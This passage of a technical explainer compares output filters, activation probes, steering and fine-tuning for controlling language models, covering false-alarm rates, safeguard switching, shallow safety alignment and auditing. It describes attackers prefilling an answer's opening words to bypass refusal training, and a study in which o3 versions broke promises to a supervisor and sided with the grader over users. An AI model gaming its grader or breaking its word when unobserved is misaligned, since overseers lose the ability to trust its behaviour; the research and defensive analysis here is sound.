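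### How false alarms add up

A streaming filter has many chances to be wrong about the same text. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging harmless text, and the checks are independent. Over 200 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the filter stops about 18% of harmless texts. After 1,000 checks it stops 63%. To keep the rate for a 200-check text at 0.1%, each check could be wrong only about once in 200,000 times.

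Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so real checks are not independent. False alarms cluster in a few texts, and a smaller share of texts is wrongly flagged than if the checks were independent. Developers can also set the threshold on whole conversations instead of single checks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers, they allowed each to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. They also averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm.

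A threshold that works on short texts can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on coding requests embedded in large codebases, averaging over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
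| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest single-token scores, from 20 scoring heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Averaging the probe's scores over the whole text dilutes a short harmful request until the probe misses it. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer, because every extra token is another chance for one. The probe in the last row largely avoids both problems, though it also differs from the others in ways besides how it combines scores.

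A second check reduces false alarms sharply if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it wrongly confirms 5% of the alarms on harmless text. The rate per check falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, and over 200 checks the filter stops

1 − 0.99995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or 1% of harmless texts instead of 18%. If the same phrases mislead both stages, and the second confirms 40% of the false alarms, the figure is 7.7%. A second stage also lets more harm through. If each stage catches 95% of harmful texts independently, the two together stop only 90%.

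In Anthropic's system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

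Refusal rates also depend on how much a filter has to cover. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered most of biology and chemistry as well as offensive cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries above, because a session can contain many queries (at 0.05% per query, 50 independent queries would give 2.5%). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the threshold to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Two months after the launch, a retrained classifier cut biology-related interventions by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

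The same calculation applies to a controller that edits whenever its probe passes a threshold. At the rates above, 18% of harmless texts would contain at least one unnecessary edit, and there would be no refusal to alert anyone to the mistake.

### Timing, view and access

| Tool | Earliest action | What it can see | After a false alarm | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the finished text | After the last word | The whole text | The reader loses a harmless reply | The text |
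| Streaming filter | After a token or sentence | The text so far | A harmless reply breaks off | The text as it appears, and a way to stop it |
| Activation filter | Before the next token | The model's state so far | A harmless reply breaks off | Permission to read activations |
| Steering | Before the next token, or before a whole passage at a planning point | The model's state so far, if it has a sensor | The model continues from an altered state | Permission to read and change activations |

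The last column often determines which method to use. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model can run its own filter on the text and keep that filter when it changes models. A probe depends on one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each model. Steering also has to run inside the software that generates the text.

An activation filter can use any reading that predicts the output well enough, but steering works only if editing the activations changes the output. In Qwen3-32B, a probe at the newline can read the coming rhyme, but edits there have almost no effect, so the reading could be good enough for a filter even though it is useless for steering. The best probe for filtering may also be awkward to use for steering. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading all layers at once, which doesn't identify a layer at which to intervene.

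Existing activation filters do not show that a probe can detect harm long before the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues had only one label for each exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would have penalized the probe for giving those sentences a low score. They therefore weighted each token's penalty in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then give the opening a low score and react when the harmful part arrives. This suits a filter that must not stop too early, but a probe for planning points would need the opposite training.

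### After a wrong decision

When a filter wrongly blocks a reply, the user can usually see that something happened. In the Claude apps, a less capable model answers instead, and a notice explains the switch. If users turn off switching, the conversation pauses and they can edit their message, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. The mistake can also affect later replies, because the replacement model stays selected for the rest of the conversation and switching back may trigger the filter again while the original request is still there. Similarly, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers who use the model through its programming interface to remove or rephrase the blocked turn, since refusals otherwise continue.

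A filter can also miss a harmful passage, which then stays in the conversation and influences later replies, but the filter did not create that passage. An unnecessary steering edit can introduce an error by turning a correct answer into a wrong one, and the model then builds on the altered words and cached values. The steered news summaries described earlier contained made-up facts before they became noticeably incoherent, so a reader might have no reason to doubt the false claims.

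Fable 5 was briefly a real case of this problem. In the model's original system card, the document that describes its safety tests, Anthropic announced hidden limits on help with building rival models. The planned methods were "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected because users could get deliberately weakened answers without knowing it, and that the company apologized within days. The revised *System Card* (2026) replaces the hidden limits with a visible switch to another model.

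Anthropic explains why it originally chose a hidden safeguard in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company says users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be broader than a hidden one and will catch more harmless requests. thezvi replies that even ten times as many visible interventions would do less damage, because people who know about hidden ones will suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd. This objection is to the secrecy, which a developer could avoid by telling users when it steers. Without such a notice, a steered reply looks like any other, whereas users can see when a reply has been blocked.

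### Stopping or redirecting

Filters have their clearest advantage when the harm lies in the document as a whole. Suppose an investment report contains only true statements but leaves out every year in which the company lost money. A reviewer can find the omission by comparing the finished report with the company's accounts. The best evidence for planning points covers about eight tokens, so there is no reason to expect that reading the model's internal state at one paragraph break would reveal what 30 pages will omit.

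Steering has the advantage when a plan can be read before the model writes the first sentence that carries it out, and the rest of the text is worth keeping. Gemma-3-27B's couplets are a small example. An edit at the newline can change the rhyme before the second line begins and still leave a complete couplet, while a filter that reads the line word by word can't confirm the rhyme until the line ends. If a false claim in a medical answer could be read as early, an edit could replace it, and the patient would get an answer instead of a refusal. Researchers have not shown this in prose. They would also have to compare the probe that reads the plan with a forecast from the text alone, such as the one in *Predict, Don't React*, which may give some of the same warning without access to activations.

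Redirecting the model also suits problems with its tone. When a model becomes dismissive towards someone in distress, there may be no particular sentence to remove, and blocking the reply leaves the person without an answer. In that situation, Herbster and colleagues' edits restored most of the compassion the model had lost.

Stopping is safer than editing when a single failure would be serious. Patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B changed the rhyme 67% of the time. If edits against dangerous instructions worked equally often, a third of the plans that the probe detected would still go ahead, whereas stopping would keep all of them from reaching the reader. Stopping is also safer when an agent is about to delete a database, because correcting the text later would not restore the data. OpenAI lists monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity among the safeguards for its Astra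 model. However, an agent halted between two steps may leave a change half finished.

### Using a planning point to call for a review

A probe at a planning point could hold back the next passage for a second check instead of triggering an edit. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 passages are harmful, and the probe flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Response to a flag | Harmful passages acted on | Harmless passages acted on |
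|---|---|---|
| Edit every flagged passage | 95 | 4,995 |
| Stop only if a second check agrees | 90 | 50 |

The second row assumes that the second check confirms 95% of the harmful passages and 1% of the harmless ones. Editing without this check would alter about 53 harmless passages for each harmful one, and some of the 95 edits to harmful passages would fail. Adding the check lets five more harmful passages through but leaves nearly all the harmless ones untouched.

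The software can delay the second check until it has better evidence. It saves the text and cache at the planning point, lets the model write the passage without showing it to anyone, and runs a text filter on the result. If the passage is harmless, the reader sees it after a short delay. If it is harmful, the software can stop, ask a person, or return to the saved point and try an edit, then check the new passage in the same way. For an agent, the software must also hold back actions, since the agent could otherwise send an email while the passage is hidden.

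Reviewing the output also lets the developer test the probe. If the model finishes a passage without an edit, the developer can compare the passage with the probe's prediction. After an edit, the developer no longer knows what the model would have written, so a false alarm looks the same as a successful correction. A few thousand comparisons on unedited, ordinary prose would show how often plans are readable in such text and whether the probe is accurate enough to trigger edits by itself.

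## Compared with fine-tuning the model

Steering changes a model's behaviour only while a controller is running, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects persist in every later conversation without a probe or a controller. A hospital that never wants its assistant to invent a dosage may prefer fine-tuning because nobody has to remember to switch it on. But anything wrong that the model learns in training also persists.

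In fine-tuning, a developer gives the model example answers, or scores the answers it writes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make good answers more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 2,560 rows and columns, B and A together contain 40,960 numbers at rank 8, 0.6% as many as W.

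### When an edit can match a weight change

Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a weight of 2, so an activation of 3 gives 6. Fine-tuning the weight to 2.2 raises the output to 6.6, and so does adding 0.3 to the activation. For an activation of 1, however, the fine-tuned layer gives 2.2 and the same edit gives 2.6. To match the weight change for every input, the edit has to be a tenth of the activation instead of a fixed amount.

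Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this comparison to the MLPs in current models. Such an MLP multiplies the activation h by two matrices, W_g and W_u, combines the results into an inner vector m, and multiplies m by a third matrix, W_d. For small changes, the output shifts by about

edit before the MLP: W_d [p ⊙ W_g Δh + q ⊙ W_u Δh]

fine-tuning: W_d [p ⊙ ΔW_g h + q ⊙ ΔW_u h] + ΔW_d m

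Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and p and q depend on the current activation. The bracketed parts have the same form, but an edit before the MLP lacks the last term, which an edit after the MLP can supply. Adila and colleagues edit later still, in the residual stream after the MLP has added its output, so the edit can also account for changes in attention. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's output.

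Even an edit made after the MLP does not fully match fine-tuning. At that point the residual stream holds x + F(x), the MLP's input plus its output. Suppose F(x) equals x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so that inputs of 1 and −1 give 2 and −1. Fine-tuning can double F alone, which gives 3 and −1. An edit that multiplies the sum by 1.5 also gives 3 for the first input, but gives −1.5 for the second. A linear edit cannot separate x from F(x) when they lie along the same direction. Fine-tuning F also has a limit, because it cannot rescale x. The formulas leave out terms that grow with the square of the change, so they are of little use for large edits.

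In experiments on six benchmarks, mostly with short answers, these edits came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters. But the edits came from small trained networks at every layer, whose output depended on the activation. When Adila and colleagues instead trained one fixed vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering, the average shortfall was 1.7 to 4.7 points. These results do not carry over to a difference of means at a single layer, which is simpler still.

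The conversion also works in the other direction. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn LoRA updates into steering vectors. They scale each update by a strength s, measure how fast the activation changes as s rises from zero, and average this rate over many prompts. The average is the vector. If it replaces the real weight change, the error has two sources:

- The activation may not change in proportion to s. The upper limit on this error grows with s², so doubling the strength quadruples it.
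- The weight change may act differently on different inputs, which a fixed vector cannot reproduce. This limit depends on how much the activations in the sample differ from one another.

The second limit is guaranteed only for the sampled activations. If the vector was computed from short prompts, the limit may not hold 2,000 tokens into a report, where the activations may be unlike any in the sample.

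### Scores for steering, prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark that compares the two approaches directly. The task is to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each model and layer. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. The table gives averages for edits at layer 20 and for the other methods on the same concepts.

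| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning, first 20 concepts only | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Single feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting did best, and simple steering vectors were far behind. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it learns an edit to the model's activations and leaves the weights unchanged. LoReFT's lead over LoRA suggests that training the intervention matters more than whether it acts on weights or activations. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers follow the instruction less well.

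Later work narrowed the gap between feature steering and LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench's test of features was unfair because the features were poorly labeled. They matched features to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. For several sites, feature steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Some of the gain may be due to easier concepts, since prompting scores rose too.

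In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) started from prompting, which had been the stronger method. They compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction shifted some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas constant steering applies the same shift to every token. They then trained edits at every layer to imitate the prompt's shifts, with a strength that depends on each token's activation. The edits scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma and 1.120 on the larger one, ahead of prompting and every LoRA variant they tested, but they made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant to the question.

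The advantage did not hold for formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of them with the best edits, compared with 85.7% with a prompt. Combining a prompt with an edit at one layer raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, so a developer who can write the prompt has little reason to use only one.

These AxBench answers are all short. The original test capped them at 128 tokens, about a paragraph, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) allows 300. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes the benchmark's concepts as often too fine-grained and not organized by subject or level of detail. A method's rank on AxBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it would steer a report of several pages.

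*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on harder tasks, but compared it only with prompting, not with fine-tuning. Steering had to impose one of five formats without any instruction in the prompt. The best steering methods succeeded in 28% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, while prompting succeeded in 90% to 96%. When the answer had to end with the sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method failed every time, on all three models. A constant push can make every token lower-case, but it probably cannot delay a sentence until the end. Edits at planning points might do better at such a task, but the benchmark did not include any.

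The benchmark also included 600 conversations in which an agent used tools over several turns. With Qwen3-8B, the best steering method succeeded in 63 of them and prompting in 57, too small a difference to favour either. One steering method shortened Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. A prompt shortened it by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47%.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

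One argument for steering throughout a text is that safety training mostly affects its opening, which Qi and colleagues called shallow alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reports their finding that training can produce apparent refusals mainly by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI in peer review, reproduces a review of Qi and colleagues' paper that summarizes two pieces of evidence. In Llama-2 and Gemma models, the next-token probabilities of versions with and without safety training differed mostly at the start of the answer. Harmful output also fell sharply when the researchers began the answer with a few words of refusal.

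This happens because a model continues from the text it already has. A refusal naturally follows "Sorry", with or without safety training, just as the steps naturally follow "Sure, here are the steps". An attacker who can write the opening words of the answer therefore skips the part that training changed most.

Herbster and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to steer at every token. It supports their case for harmful requests that a model would normally refuse, but less so for their honesty edits, which lost much of their effect when applied only to the reply and not the prompt. The finding also does not show that all fine-tuning is shallow, since training a model to write in French, for instance, has to change every sentence.

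According to the same review, Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. One trains the model on answers that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, so that it learns to recover. The other limits how much later fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the early tokens, which protects only the opening of the answer. Both measurably improved resistance to a range of attacks.

A newer approach trains the model to judge the request before answering. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment and then a token that records its decision. The effect of training is now spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades in the reply. Replacing the decision token makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new token. Training also made the reply somewhat more resistant, but much of the protection still depends on a few tokens, and an attacker who can change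 them can do harm.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) avoids retraining. Partway through an answer, it inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Activations at these markers also separate harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at ordinary tokens, so a developer can insert the markers wherever a long text needs checking. However, this check covers only the text so far and is not evidence of what the model plans to write next.

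### Steering during training

A developer may know that training data will teach the model something useful along with an unwanted trait, such as flattery. One option is to steer against the trait after fine-tuning. Another is to add a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait, during fine-tuning and remove it when training ends, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025.

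Developers can use a steering vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning a trait they want to avoid, by pushing the model towards that trait while it trains. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights so that the model's score on a flattery scale rose from 2 to 5. If a vector supplies the extra 3 points during training, the weights don't need to change to produce them. When the vector is removed, the score returns to about 2, and the model keeps the useful lessons from the data. In practice, training is unlikely to separate flattery from the useful lessons this cleanly. The method also requires a vector for the trait in advance, so it can't protect against a problem nobody expected.

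Training can also make a steering effect permanent. Kunda and colleagues mention Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, a method that changes weights to simulate an edit to activations. A developer could test an edit first, while it is easy to switch off, and train it in only if it works. For an edit at a planning point, the training examples would have to include many passages where no edit should happen, or the model might learn to apply the change everywhere.

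Weight changes and edits can also be trained together, but Adila and colleagues found that the two tend to learn the same thing. Forcing them to use separate directions helped a little. Qwen3-4B then scored 38.8% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 37.0% for full fine-tuning and 38.3% for the better of two LoRA versions.

### Learning to please the grader

Fine-tuning on scored answers is a form of reinforcement learning, and the scores often come from an automated grader. The model may learn to get high scores instead of learning to do what its developers intend. The scores would not reveal this, because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

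In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and act accordingly.

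In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it saw any documents. A model that keeps its word only when it believes the grader values honesty may break it when it thinks nobody is checking.

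The researchers found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had just absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the result. The finding comes from one training run on capabilities, so it does not show that every form of fine-tuning has this effect.

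Reinforcement learning rewards whatever satisfies the grader over a long training run and stores the result in the weights. A steering controller has a related problem, because it can hold a probe's reading at the setpoint while the text gets worse. But the controller does not train the model to satisfy the probe, and its effect largely ends when a developer switches it off and clears the cache. If a developer used the probe's reading as the reward, fine-tuning could train the model to satisfy the probe while the text gets worse, and that change would be stored in the weights.

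### Steering as a test instrument

Steering can help find what training has taught a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic tested this on Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit for a high score, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is better evidence of what the model had learned than the probes alone.

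Auditors can also steer a model towards honesty and ask what it is hiding. Herbster and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, and found that their honesty edits doubled the rate at which questioning uncovered those behaviours. The steering direction came from a model without the behaviours, so the auditors did not need to know in advance what they were looking for.

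This kind of audit is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. Steering may fail to reveal a model's secret because the edit was too weak or used the wrong direction. It can also cause misbehaviour that the model would not otherwise show. Bas and Novak, for example, used vectors built to increase hallucination (made-up facts) and raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with random directions of the same size, and check for the suspected behaviour without steering.

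### Cost, reversal, inspection and unfamiliar contexts

| | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before use | Training data and a training run | A few hundred examples for a simple vector, or a training run for a learned edit |
| Cost in use | None, if the developer merges the change into the weights | Software that edits activations, and usually a probe |
| Reversal | Restore the old weights or remove the LoRA addition | Switch off the edit and clear the altered cache |
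| Inspection | Mostly by testing behaviour | The direction, strength and position of each edit are on record |
| Unfamiliar contexts | The change persists, including any shortcut the model learned | The edit may weaken or reverse |

Steering can take much less preparation than fine-tuning. Bas and Novak used 200 examples for each steering vector, while Højmark and colleagues trained each copy of a model on about 20 million tokens to give it two new beliefs. This comparison is rough because the aims differed. For a service with millions of users, running costs may matter more than preparation, and fine-tuning has the advantage there.

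A developer can undo full fine-tuning only if they have kept the old weights, and restoring them also discards anything useful the model learned in the same training. Undoing either steering or fine-tuning does not change what the model has already written.

An inspector can learn exactly what the software did to the model from a record of edits, which is more than they could learn from a list of millions of altered weights. However, the record does not show how later layers processed the edit. In a small Llama model, Heyman and Vandeputte found that activations edited at one layer were further from those produced by prompting than unedited activations were, but that later layers brought them closer again.

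Both steering and fine-tuning can fail when the context changes. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right. When steering fails, it is often because a fixed direction doesn't suit the new task. All five steering methods that Cai and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B improved its accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points on the kind of maths problem used to derive the vectors. None improved it on a different set of competition problems, although four improved it on a third set of 30 problems.

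Fine-tuning can put a controller in an unfamiliar context, because it may change the activations that the probe reads and the layers that respond to the edit. The honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues took from the original Llama still worked after harmful fine-tuning, so a vector can remain effective after retraining. A planning point may be more fragile, since it depends on a specific computation happening at a specific token. A developer should repeat the patching test after each round of fine-tuning before relying on the same point.
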